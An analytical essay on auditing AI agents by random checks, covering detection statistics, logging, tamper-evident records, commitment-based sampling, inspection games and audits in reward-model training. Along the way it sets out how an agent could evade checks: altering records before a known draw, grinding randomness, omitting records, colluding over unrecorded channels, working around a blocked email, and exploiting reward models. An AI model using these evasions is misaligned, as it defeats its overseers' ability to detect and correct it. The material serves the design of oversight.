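After 50 clean checks, the purchasing company can estimate that its violation rate is below about 6%. If there were nearly 60 bad orders a day, the daily sample would still be clean about one day in 20. After 1,000 clean checks, which take 20 working days, the upper limit falls to 0.3%, or about 60 bad orders among 20,000.

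The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of samples would be clean. It is not the probability that the company's rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the enforcer had reason to believe beforehand.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who described keyhole operations as safe because no patient in their series had suffered a catastrophe. In the published series Eypasch examined, no patient lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The upper bounds on the risk nevertheless ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the number of patients in the series.

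Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. A test with 520 prompts and no harmful output puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would pass such a test 59% of the time. Kaur also compares how likely a clean result is under two possible rates, to measure how much it should change an evaluator's mind. For the purchasing company, 50 clean checks are 61% likely if 1% of orders are bad and 78% likely if 0.5% are. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally probable would still give the 1% rate a 44% probability after the clean checks.

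The bound is weaker than 3/*n* if checks miss some violations. With a hit rate of *d*, it becomes 3/(*nd*), so 3,000 clean checks at IMMACULATE's illustrative hit rate of 1% only put the rate of cheating below 10%. Similar cases also provide less information than independent ones. Kaur approximates this effect with a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. If the company's 1,000 checks came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 526 independent checks, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 0.6%.

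A biased selection is worse, because more checks don't fix it. An employee who checks only morning orders learns nothing about afternoon orders, however many checks come back clean, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. The IPPC standard also forbids inspectors from repeating a properly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. At a 1% violation rate, a company that took a second sample of 50 whenever the first contained a violation would get a clean sample about 84% of the time.

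### Catching an offender, estimating a rate or stopping an act

An enforcer trying to catch a repeat offender needs to detect only one violation, so it can succeed while missing most of them. If an agent placed 100 bad orders a day, 50 checks would find at least one 99.5% of the time, although on average they would find only five. Detecting one violation can also lead to others. Aslam and colleagues expect a discrepancy in one precinct to trigger a wider investigation, and the company could check the rest of the agent's orders and cancel any that have not shipped.

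Estimating a violation rate takes more data than catching an offender. Kaur cites an evaluation of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper end is about nine times the lower. The sample must also be random. The IPPC standard allows inspectors who only want to find a pest to pick the units most likely to be infested, but they cannot then infer how much of the consignment is infested.

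Random checks are a poor way to stop a single harmful act. A 5% checking rate gives at most a 5% chance of examining it, and the check usually comes too late. In IMMACULATE, the auditor asks for a proof after the customer has the answer, and Lim and Yong's simulated service also returns answers before proofs. The purchasing company could hold the selected orders until an employee had checked them, but the other 95% would still go out unchecked. To have a 95% chance of stopping one order that could bankrupt it, the company would have to check 950 of the 1,000 orders before they went out, even if its checks never missed a bad order.

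## What evidence a sampled check needs

In the detection formula, the hit rate *d* accounts for everything that can go wrong after the enforcer draws an item. Suppose the purchasing company's employee opens one of the day's 50 selected orders and finds the price paid, but nobody saved what the other suppliers were offering that morning. The employee can't tell whether the order broke the rule, so *d* is zero for orders like this one.

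In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list five things an auditor must establish to reach a defensible verdict on an AI agent: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with the rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They argue that a verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy if any of the five is missing. An enforcer who samples needs all five for every action drawn. Nobody should know in advance which actions will be drawn, so the evidence has to exist for all of them.

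Losses at different stages compound. If 90% of bad orders leave a record, 80% of those records include the competing offers, and the employee recognises 90% of the violations the records reveal, the hit rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. At a violation rate of 1%, a 95% chance of finding a violation then takes 461 checks instead of 299. This assumes the gaps are scattered at random. If nobody saves the offers of one particular supplier, checks will keep missing the orders that should have gone to it.

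### Recording enough to judge an action later

A log can list every action and still contain too little detail for a check. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a log shows that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or what data it received. They therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of necessary details that the log preserves for each action.

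One missing detail can make a whole norm uncheckable. If an agent needs a user's approval before using a certain tool, but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't decide whether any use of the tool complied, however many uses the log contains. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a possible verdict alongside compliance and violation, and an enforcer has to choose how to count it. If 45 of the company's 50 checks are clean and 5 are undecidable, the violation rate in the sample is zero if the company ignores the undecidable checks and 10% if it counts them as violations. Ignoring them may be reasonable if they were undecidable because a supplier's website was down, but it would reward an agent that can make its own records incomplete.

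Running the agent again does not reliably fill such gaps. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes a credit experiment in which a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the earlier refusal. Outside providers often decide when such updates happen, and Han found that keeping a hosted model at the same version does not preserve everything that affected a decision. The purchasing company has the same problem with suppliers' prices, which may have changed by the afternoon, so it has to save the offers when the agent places the order, especially if the check may come days later.

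Saving evidence can take far less time than examining it. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, applies rules to them before they run, and keeps signed records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. At one call per order, recording all 1,000 orders would add about 8 seconds a day, while checking them would take 100 hours. An enforcer who has time to check only 5% of orders can therefore record all of them.

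The only evidence on how often developers do so is indirect. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. They infer that such projects are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the scan did not test whether an auditor could use the logs.

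### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Complete records don't settle a case if people disagree about what the norm requires. The purchasing rule requires the cheapest approved supplier that can deliver on time, but people may disagree about whether the price includes shipping. If one supplier is $3 cheaper before shipping and $2 more expensive after it, two employees with the same records may reach opposite verdicts. "On time" could also mean by the date on the order or by the date stock runs out.

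The company can test for this by having two employees independently check the same 50 orders. If they disagree on five, the sample can't reliably distinguish a violation rate of 1% from one of 5%. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules a machine can check, such as a ban on external network calls after an agent has read certain data, unless it has sanitised the data. Rewriting a norm in this form makes verdicts consistent, though the precise version may miss some of the conduct the original was meant to prevent.

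### Tracing an act to an agent

An enforcer can often repair a violation without knowing who committed it. The company can cancel an overpriced order even if it doesn't know which of its 20 agents placed it, but it must identify the agent before imposing a sanction or examining the agent's other orders.

Delegation makes it harder to assign responsibility from a log. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an outside company's add-on to request data. The log records the second agent's request, but not who started the task or that the agent selected the add-on while running. An auditor can therefore see which agent made the request but not how to divide responsibility.

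When logs are missing, the output may contain clues about which agent produced it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that embeds a faint statistical pattern in each agent's text, specific to that agent. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, though alternative methods achieved 4% at most. A result that weak might help direct an investigation but would be a poor basis for a sanction.

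### Who could have altered the records

The agent, the company operating it and the provider running the model may all be able to change a log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by which of these parties could falsify it undetected.

| Grade | Evidence | Falsification that could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Changes by the agent, operator or provider |
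| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the operator or provider |
| 2 | Signed records, with a fingerprint of the log held by an outside witness | False records that the provider creates before the witness receives the fingerprint |
| 3 | Records made under attestation, in which secure hardware certifies which program ran | Falsification by someone who has compromised the hardware or its certification |

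Nian and colleagues use a different scale, based on technique. It runs from no protection, through logs that only allow additions and logs in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, to signed records. The two scales can rank the same log differently. A provider that holds the signing key can rewrite its log and sign it again, and nobody will notice unless someone outside has kept an earlier hash. For an enforcer who doesn't trust the provider, a hash kept by an outsider matters more than the signature.

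Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to an agent that matches purchase orders with invoices and flags exceptions. If an operator later deletes an exception from the log, an internal audit team using the provider's logs has no chance of detecting it. An outside firm with signed and witnessed records detects and reports it 90% of the time, but that figure is an assumption about how reliably the firm reports what it finds. The calculation therefore shows only that the better evidence is necessary.

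Even the highest grade doesn't guarantee that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded the content of 3,413 web addresses. For 74 of them, its program stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. A signature on such a record would be valid but would cover only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record also state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why.

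### Committing to the records before the draw

Someone who can edit records can correct the ones an enforcer is about to open. Du, Jia and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Uncheatable grid computing* (2004). In grid computing, a supervisor divides a huge computation among other people's machines. Each participant has to evaluate a function for every input on a list and return the interesting results, but could save work by evaluating only some of them.

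The remedy is commitment-based sampling, which Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, illustrate with eight results. The participant puts them through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. It is practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. If the first four results are 3, 8, 18 and 7, the participant computes

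*C* = hash(3, 8), *D* = hash(18, 7) and *A* = hash(*C*, *D*).

The other four results give *B* in the same way. The participant then sends the supervisor *R* = hash(*A*, *B*), a single fingerprint of all eight results.

The supervisor draws positions at random only after receiving *R*. If the draw selects the second result, the participant sends that result, 8, along with 3, *D* and *B*. The supervisor uses these to recompute *C*, then *A*, then *R*. If the recomputed *R* matches the one received earlier, the participant had committed to 8 before the draw. The supervisor also evaluates the function for the second input to check whether 8 is correct.

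The method needs little communication because each opened result requires only one hash per level of the tree. In Murugesan and Du's application to drug discovery, the supervisor recomputed 1,000 of 10 billion scores, and the participant sent 0.53 megabytes instead of 20 gigabytes. For the purchasing company's 1,000 daily orders, each opened record would need about ten hashes.

If the supervisor announced the positions before receiving *R*, the participant could compute those 1,000 scores honestly and invent the rest. Every check would succeed, although the participant had done only one ten-millionth of the work. A purchasing agent that received the list of 50 orders first could raise the competing offers in those records until its own choices looked cheapest. The enforcer's chance of detecting a violation would then be zero at any checking rate. The agent also has to commit to its records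 soon after it acts, since the commitment can't reveal changes made before it. Taking a fingerprint every hour leaves less time for such changes than taking one at midnight.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking language-model computations spread over many machines, relies on the machines committing to their records before the sample is drawn. The commitment makes the records binding, and drawing afterwards makes the selection unpredictable. Once every machine has posted a fingerprint, a hash of all the fingerprints determines the draw. But if the fingerprints are visible as they arrive, the last machine to post could try different ones until it gets a favorable draw, as in the attack that Lim and Yong warn of.

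Randomness from an outside source prevents this. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes NoCherry, a protocol in which the draw depends on a random value that an independent network publishes shortly after the data's owner commits to the data. But the owner could still commit several times, with a slight change each time, and show auditors only the most favorable draw. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample is 100 items, the chance of escaping detection is 35% with one attempt and 88% with five.

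NoCherry therefore requires both sides to agree on a name for the audit in advance, and independent servers register only one commitment under that name. After the draw, the auditor checks what the servers registered, so the owner can't abandon an unfavourable draw and blame a technical fault. Karamuk and colleagues also count a selected item as a failure if the owner doesn't open it. Otherwise an owner could claim to have lost the incriminating records.

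A commitment covers only the records that the agent included in it. If the purchasing agent commits to only 980 of its 1,000 orders, the sample contains no information about the other 20. To find the omission, the company would have to compare the number of committed orders with an independent source, such as its bank payments.

### Sampling the unit that the norm governs

Some norms apply to several actions together. Suppose the company may spend at most $5,000 a day with any one supplier, and an agent places two orders of $3,000 with the same supplier on the same day. Each order looks fine by itself. If the enforcer draws 50 of the day's 1,000 orders, the chance of drawing both is

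50/1,000 × 49/999 = 0.25%.

If the enforcer instead draws 5% of supplier-days, each made up of all the orders placed with one supplier on one day, it has a 5% chance of drawing the pair. With 100 suppliers receiving ten orders each, it would draw five supplier-days. Each would take an hour to check, at six minutes per order, so the total work would still be five hours. As with checking all of one agent's orders, the disadvantage is that the enforcer is more likely to miss violations concentrated in a few groups.

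The gap widens as a violation involves more actions. If three orders break the limit only together, sampling single orders catches all three about 0.01% of the time, while sampling supplier-days still catches them 5% of the time. A database could add up each supplier's daily total instantly, so the company should check this limit for every supplier. Sampling by group is more useful when connecting the orders takes judgement, for example when an agent may have split one purchase between two suppliers to stay below an approval threshold. Grouping by supplier-day would separate those two orders, so the enforcer might group orders by project instead.

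The unit to sample may also include actions that failed. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who samples only the sent email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the policy, so the unit to sample is the whole run, including retries and approvals.

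The commitment also needs to fix which orders belong to each supplier-day. Otherwise, an agent that commits to 1,000 separate orders could open one of the two $3,000 orders and omit the other.

### False alarms when violations are rare

Checks can also flag honest actions. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but it also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. (By the same reasoning as for clean samples, 48 successes out of 48 are still compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.)

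Write *a* for the false-alarm rate, the probability that a check flags an action that complied. The share of flags that are correct is then

*fd* / (*fd* + (1 − *f*)*a*).

Suppose the company's checks have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Over 20 working days it makes 1,000 checks, with these results on average:

| Violation rate | Violations flagged | Honest orders flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
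|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 10.8 | 88% |
| 1% | 8 | 11.9 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 12.0 | 6% |

At a violation rate of 1%, the employee flags about one order a day, and most of the flags are wrong. More checks produce proportionally more correct flags and more false alarms. False alarms also accumulate against honest agents. After 50 checks, an agent that has never broken the rule has a 45% chance (1 − 0.988^50) of at least one flag. IMMACULATE's auditors therefore tolerate a few flags before they fail a provider.

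False alarms distort estimates too. In the 1% case, the company would flag 2% of the orders it checks, twice the true violation rate. If it knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

*f* = (share flagged − *a*) / (*d* − *a*) = (0.0199 − 0.012) / (0.80 − 0.012) ≈ 1%.

Checking flagged orders again helps far more than drawing a larger sample. If a second employee independently rechecks the 20 flagged orders with the same error rates, about 6.4 real violations and 0.14 false alarms remain, so 98% of the confirmed flags are correct. The rechecks take two hours over the 20 days. The company also misses more real violations, since it confirms about 6.4 of the 10 in its sample, down from the 8 it first flagged.

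This depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies that their errors had a correlation of about 0.44. If the verdicts of the company's two AI reviewers were this correlated on both honest and bad orders, the second check would confirm about 7.1 violations and 5.3 false alarms, so only 57% of the confirmed flags would be correct. The study's judges scored generated text, so the correlation may differ for audits. A second reviewer that works differently, such as a program that compares the recorded prices, may help more than another language model.

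Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend reporting a check's false-alarm rate together with its detection rate, since a check that flagged everything would detect every violation. A check can also miss most of what it is meant to detect. In the study of web addresses, 298 pages changed between observations, but 294 of them kept the same length, so a program that compared lengths would have detected only 1.3% of the changed pages.

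### Reconstructing actions that nobody observed

Sometimes an enforcer can infer an action it did not observe from the action's effects. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) illustrates this with three robots that move between offices. A robot must not enter an office that another robot occupies at the start of the move, and cameras cover only some of the corridors.

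The robots start in offices *a*, *d* and *e*. A camera records the robot in *a* moving to *b*, but no camera records the other two robots' moves. In the next step, a camera records the robot that started in *e* leaving *a*. It must have moved from *e* to *a* in the first step, when *a* counted as occupied, so it broke the norm. The robot in *d* could have moved only to *a* or *e*, which were both occupied, so it also broke the norm. A monitor that checked only the recorded moves would detect neither violation.

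Criado and Such require the method never to report a violation that didn't happen. It reaches a verdict only if every action that the robot could have taken leads to the same one. Considering all combinations of actions takes exponentially longer as the number of agents grows, so they also developed a faster version that considers each agent separately. They tested it in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots:

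| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected from observed actions alone | Violations detected with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

Criado and Such report an average improvement of 39% in this experiment and 74% in another with randomly generated actions and norms. An enforcer also needs context, as the middle column shows. With cameras in 20% of corridors, the ordinary monitor detected only 11% of violations, probably because it often recorded a robot entering an office but had no data on whether another robot was there.

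These gains depend on the monitor having a model of which actions are possible and what each one does, and on the assumption that only the agents' actions change the situation. The simulated robots also moved at random, whereas an agent trying to avoid detection could choose actions that leave fewer clues. Still, the approach can work with ordinary business records. If a warehouse receives 100 units and the recorded orders add up to 80, at least one order is missing or wrong, even if the company can't yet tell who placed it.

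### When more checks do not help

If a violation leaves no trace, its hit rate is zero, and so is the chance of detecting it, however many checks are run. Suppose a purchasing agent agrees with a supplier's agent, over an unrecorded channel, to favour that supplier whenever prices are equal. Every order still complies with the purchasing rule, so the company would need to check a substitute norm, such as a limit on how often one supplier wins a tie.

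Extra checks also don't help when people can't agree on a standard. If the norm is only that the agent should treat suppliers fairly, running 5,000 checks instead of 50 gives a more precise estimate of how often a particular reviewer objects, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer is right. Whoever wrote the norm has to decide what fairness requires before a sample can measure compliance.

Later checks also can't undo some harms. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that emails information to someone who should not have received it. Even if the company examined every email the next morning, the recipient would still have the information. Aegis can hold a call until a person approves it. When an enforcer can't hold actions, a later check can reduce such harm only by influencing what agents, or the people who control them, do next.

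## When the prospect of a random check deters

A random check can discourage a violation if whoever controls the agent expects to lose more by getting caught than to gain by getting away with it. Suppose an outside vendor runs the purchasing agent and can earn a $200 commission by steering an order to a supplier that isn't the cheapest. If a check reveals this, the company cancels the order, so the vendor never receives the commission, and the contract obliges the vendor to pay $1,000. Write *V* for the gain from an undetected violation and *L* for the sanction. The company catches a steered order with probability *pd*, so steering it earns the vendor, on average,

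(1 − *pd*)*V* − *pdL*.

A vendor that cares only about average profit complies when this amount is zero or less, which means when

*pd* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*).

With *V* at $200 and *L* at $1,000, the company has to catch at least 200/1,200, or 16.7%, of steered orders to deter the vendor. It checks only 5%. Even if the checks recognise every steered order they cover, the vendor earns an average of 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $140 per steered order, so it gains by steering every order it can. Without more checks, the company would have to raise the sanction to $3,800 to deter the vendor, or to $4,800 if checks recognise only 80% of steered orders.

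If the company can't take back the commission from a vendor it catches, the vendor complies only if *pd* is at least *V*/*L*, or 20% in the example.

Checks that fail to deter one violation may still deter a less tempting one. At a 5% checking rate and a $1,000 sanction, an agent would lose money on average by steering for any commission below about $53. The company's 50 checks might therefore stop small favours without affecting large ones.

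The condition also assumes a separate sanction for each violation. Suppose the contract instead allows a single penalty of $3,800, however many steered orders the company finds. Steering one order then earns the vendor nothing on average, but steering ten earns 10 × 190 = $1,900 in commissions against an expected penalty of 0.401 × 3,800 = $1,525. The company can remove the advantage of steering many orders by reviewing all of the vendor's orders after it finds the first bad one. If it then cancels all ten commissions, steering ten orders loses the vendor about $330 on average.

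### How a sanction affects a program

A program has no money to lose, so a sanction has to change its behaviour in some other way. In the example, the vendor that owns the program pays the penalty and can then alter the program or its instructions. This can work even if the vendor didn't intend the violations, since repeated penalties give it a reason to look for their cause.

Checks can also reduce violations through training. A developer can give a low score to a response that violates a norm, and training then makes similar responses less likely, even if the program doesn't know that checks exist. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "incentive" to mean only a training signal that makes a behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

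An agent built on a language model may also reason about consequences that it reads in its instructions. The design in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) shows an agent its pay, tenure and role before each task, then adjusts its budget and authority according to its record. Software outside the model enforces the budgets and permissions, because the agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Only experiments can settle whether a language model treats lower pay as a loss.

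The available sanctions also differ from those for people. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) considers an overseer who can respond to suspicious audit signals by demanding more evidence, confining the agent to a sandbox (an environment where it can do no outside harm), retraining it or revoking its permissions. Revoking a permission prevents further violations that require it, even if the prospect of losing it did not deter the agent.

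A contract penalty can deter a vendor before it ever breaks the norm. A penalty applied in training usually changes a program's behavior only after the program has committed violations and checks have caught some of them.

### Why some violations remain

So far the checking rate has been fixed. If the company instead decides each day whether checking is worthwhile, its decision depends on what it expects the vendor to do, and the vendor's decision depends on how much checking it expects. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its many versions, including some in which the inspected party manipulates the data.

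Assume that a check costs the company $4 of an employee's time, that an undetected steered order costs it $400, and that checks never miss. Leaving aside the value of the penalty to the company, the results for a single order are:

| | Company checks | Company does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor steers the order | Vendor −$1,000, company −$4 | Vendor +$200, company −$400 |
| Vendor complies | Vendor $0, company −$4 | Vendor $0, company $0 |

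No combination of fixed choices is stable. If the company always checks, the vendor complies. If the vendor always complies, the company saves $4 per order by not checking, and the vendor then gains by steering. In equilibrium both sides have to be unpredictable. The company checks with a probability of 16.7%, which makes steering and complying equally profitable for the vendor. The vendor steers a share *f* of orders that makes checking and not checking equally costly for the company:

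*f* × 400 = 4, so *f* = 1%.

Some violations therefore remain because without any, the company would have no reason to check.

A heavier sanction does not reduce violations. Raising the penalty *L* to $2,000 lowers the equilibrium checking rate from 16.7% to 9.1%, but the vendor still steers 1% of orders, because that rate depends only on the company's costs. Cheaper checks do reduce violations. If a better screen cut each check from six minutes to one, a check would cost $0.67 and the equilibrium violation rate would fall to 0.17%. With six-minute checks, the rate would fall to 0.29% if the company counted the $1,000 penalty as income, because catching a steered order would then be worth $1,400.

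Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern in a game between two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that chooses which answers to check. In equilibrium, the share of answers without misconduct is

(reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + penalty for checking a good answer).

If these are 10, 1 and 2 units, 75% of answers are good. The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it reduces auditing without changing the share of good answers. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 100 units would increase that share to 97%.

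Models that learn gradually do not necessarily settle at this equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a controller that changed both models' rewards during training. They tested it on programming problems, where the solver, a 7-billion-parameter model, could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. With the controller, the share of samples in which the solver offered a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, whereas it ended at 59.8% under the best fixed-reward method.

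On a separate set of problems, wrong programs were 32% less common than under one of the fixed-reward methods, but the solver declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run. The auditor also saw every program, so the experiment supports adjusting rewards as the models learn but provides little evidence about random checking. A related post, *alignment as equilibrium design*, raises a further limit, which is that anyone who wants good behaviour where nobody can check it must rely on how training generalises.

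### Committing to a checking rate

The company does much better if it can fix its checking rate in advance and convince the vendor that it will stick to that rate. In the equilibrium without commitment, the company loses an average of $4 per order, the same as if it checked every order. Suppose it commits to checking 17% of orders. The vendor would then lose an average of 0.17 × $1,000 − 0.83 × $200 = $4 on each order it steered, so it complies. Checking costs the company an average of 0.17 × $4 = $0.68 per order. On 1,000 orders a day, its loss falls from $4,000 to $680.

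The checking rate has hardly changed, but the commitment changes the vendor's response. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, shows this effect for inspections spread over many periods. An inspector who commits uses the same random schedule as one who doesn't, but the inspected party acts legally as long as any inspections remain, instead of sometimes cheating. In Avenhaus and Okada (1992), *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, the inspected party also complies under reasonable assumptions when inspections can raise false alarms. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) extends the idea to one overseer and many different agents, with an audit probability for each report.

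A commitment is hard to keep, however, because once the vendor complies, the company pays $680 a day for checks that find nothing. It could save the money by quietly stopping, but a vendor that expected this would start steering orders again. *Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking whether employees misuse patients' records, suggests that employees could learn the audit strategy either because the hospital publishes its algorithm or by observation. The purchasing company could draw its sample with public randomness and report how many checks it made. The vendor would then know the rate of checks but not which orders the company will select.

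Committing to a 17% rate would take 170 checks a day, and the company has time for 50. It could find more staff or raise the sanction to $4,000, which would make a 5% rate sufficient. It also has to guess *V*. If some commissions are worth $500, a rate chosen for $200 won't deter agents from taking them.

Enforcers may have reason to prefer a checking rate that is too low. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014), simulated agents travelling along lanes, each with a required direction. Without this norm, agents got in each other's way because they couldn't see one another. The agents were selfish and knew the probability of detection. The enforcer collected a fine for each violation it detected and paid for monitoring and sanctions. With ten agents, its profit was highest at a detection probability of 3% and disappeared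 at about 9%.

Fagundes and colleagues warn that a 3% rate may leave so many coordination problems that the norms no longer serve their purpose. Fines bring in money only while agents keep breaking the norm, so an enforcer who depends on them has little incentive to seek full compliance. The experiment measured income and cost but not how many conflicts between agents each rate prevented. A designer would need that figure to decide how much a higher rate is worth.

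### Rare checks with heavy sanctions

If the deterrent effect depends only on the average loss, the cheapest policy is to check very rarely and punish very severely. This argument goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offence as a rational choice that weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment. Checks use up labour, whereas a larger fine costs the enforcer little more to impose than a small one. For the purchasing company, with a perfect hit rate and a commission of $200, each of these combinations is just enough:

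| Checking rate | Checks per day | Cost of checking per day | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 167 | $667 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 50 | $200 | $3,800 |
| 1% | 10 | $40 | $19,800 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $4 | $199,800 |

The checking rate in the last row would save the company almost all of its checking costs. But a sanction deters only up to the amount the other side can lose. If the vendor has $50,000 and can go bankrupt, its expected loss from steering an order at a 0.1% checking rate is $50, far less than the commission. With that limit, the company has to check at least 200/50,200, or 0.4%, of orders. For sanctions on the program itself, the limit is whatever the owner loses when the program stops working.

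Severe sanctions can also harm the enforcer. In *Audit Games*, the hospital incurs a loss for choosing a high level of punishment. If the purchasing company punished violations by switching off its agent, employees would have to place every order by hand, which would cost $4,000 a day.

Wrongful findings are a further objection. Suppose again that checks recognise 80% of steered orders but also flag 1.2% of honest ones. An honest vendor now pays the sanction from time to time, so complying is less attractive. The sanction needed is

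*L* = *V*(1 − *pd*) / (*p*(*d* − *a*)),

where *a* is the false-alarm rate. At a 5% checking rate this is about $4,870, only slightly more than the $4,800 needed without false alarms. But the 50 daily checks would produce an average of 0.6 wrongful findings, which would cost an honest vendor about $2,900 a day. If the company made five checks a day and raised the sanction to $50,600, the average cost would be similar, but it would arrive as one enormous penalty about every 17 days. Honest vendors would probably charge more or refuse the contract. An independent recheck of each flagged order would remove most of these errors.

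When checks are rare, whether a violator is punished depends on luck, even if the checks reach correct findings. At a 0.1% checking rate, a vendor that steered 500 orders would have a 61% chance of escaping any sanction and keeping $100,000. The average penalty for steering one order is almost the same at a 5% rate as at a 0.1% rate, but the standard deviation is about $830 at 5% and about $6,300 at 0.1%. A cautious owner might fear the 0.1% policy more, which would strengthen Becker's case, but a program that learns from its own results would mostly experience violations that paid off.

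*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly this uncertainty grows. In the paper's setting, several agents each propose an answer and state their confidence that it is relevant. A platform uses only the proposals with the highest stated confidence, so agents have a reason to exaggerate. The platform later audits a random share of proposals and pays each agent partly according to how accurate its confidence was. When it audits only 10% of proposals, it multiplies the audited part of each payment by ten to keep the average payment the same.

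Under this rule, honest reporting has the highest expected payoff at any audit rate, but the variance of the payments grows in proportion to one divided by the rate. In two tests with six agents each, auditing 10% of proposals instead of all of them multiplied the variance by 15.4 and 30.1. The increase was more than tenfold because payments under full audits don't depend on which proposals happen to be selected. At the 10% rate, the platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. The proof that honesty is best assumes that agents care only about average payoff, so it doesn't cover an owner who would refuse such a gamble.

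### Training language models under random audits

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether frequent checks or heavy sanctions work better in training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores responses as a substitute for human judgement. Reward models make mistakes that the language model can learn to exploit, for instance by giving confident details about things that do not exist. Wang and colleagues use the term "rent" for the part of a score that better quality does not justify, by analogy with firms that profit from a regulator's mistakes. They measured quality with a "gold" score, the average of two larger reward models.

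The audit experiment used a language model and a reward model, both built on Qwen3-1.7B. Unaudited responses received the reward model's score, while audited responses received the gold score minus a fine proportional to any rent above a tolerance. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that 90% of the model's responses before this training fell below it. They compared three policies with the same expected fine: a 2% audit rate with a fine of 50, a 5% rate with a fine of 20, and a 20% rate with a fine of 5. They trained the model three times under each policy, for 600 steps each time.

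Two judge models then compared responses from before and after training on 300 prompts. The win rate in the table is how often they preferred the later response. The other column gives the share of the rise in the reward model's score that the gold score did not support.

| Audits during training | Win rate | Unsupported share of score gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% at random, fine of 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
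| 5% at random, fine of 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% at random, fine of 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted, 8.2% in practice | 73.1% | 5% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Becker's model predicts no change. Rare audits with heavy fines were hardly better than no audits.

Raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% added 3.7 points, but raising it from 5% to 20% added only 0.5. With three runs per policy, the results fit a minimum useful audit rate somewhere below 5% about as well as they fit a gradual rise.

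Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the variance of the training signal. Training compares each response with others to the same prompt and adjusts the model according to the difference. The lowest value of this difference was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −28.7 with 2% audits, so a few fined responses dominated each adjustment.

The unsupported share of the score was about the same at a 2% audit rate as at 5%, half the level without audits. By this measure, the heavy fines did discourage the exploitation they targeted, but the judges did not rate the model's responses as better. The measure favours audited runs because audits feed the gold score into training, so Wang and colleagues relied on separate judges.

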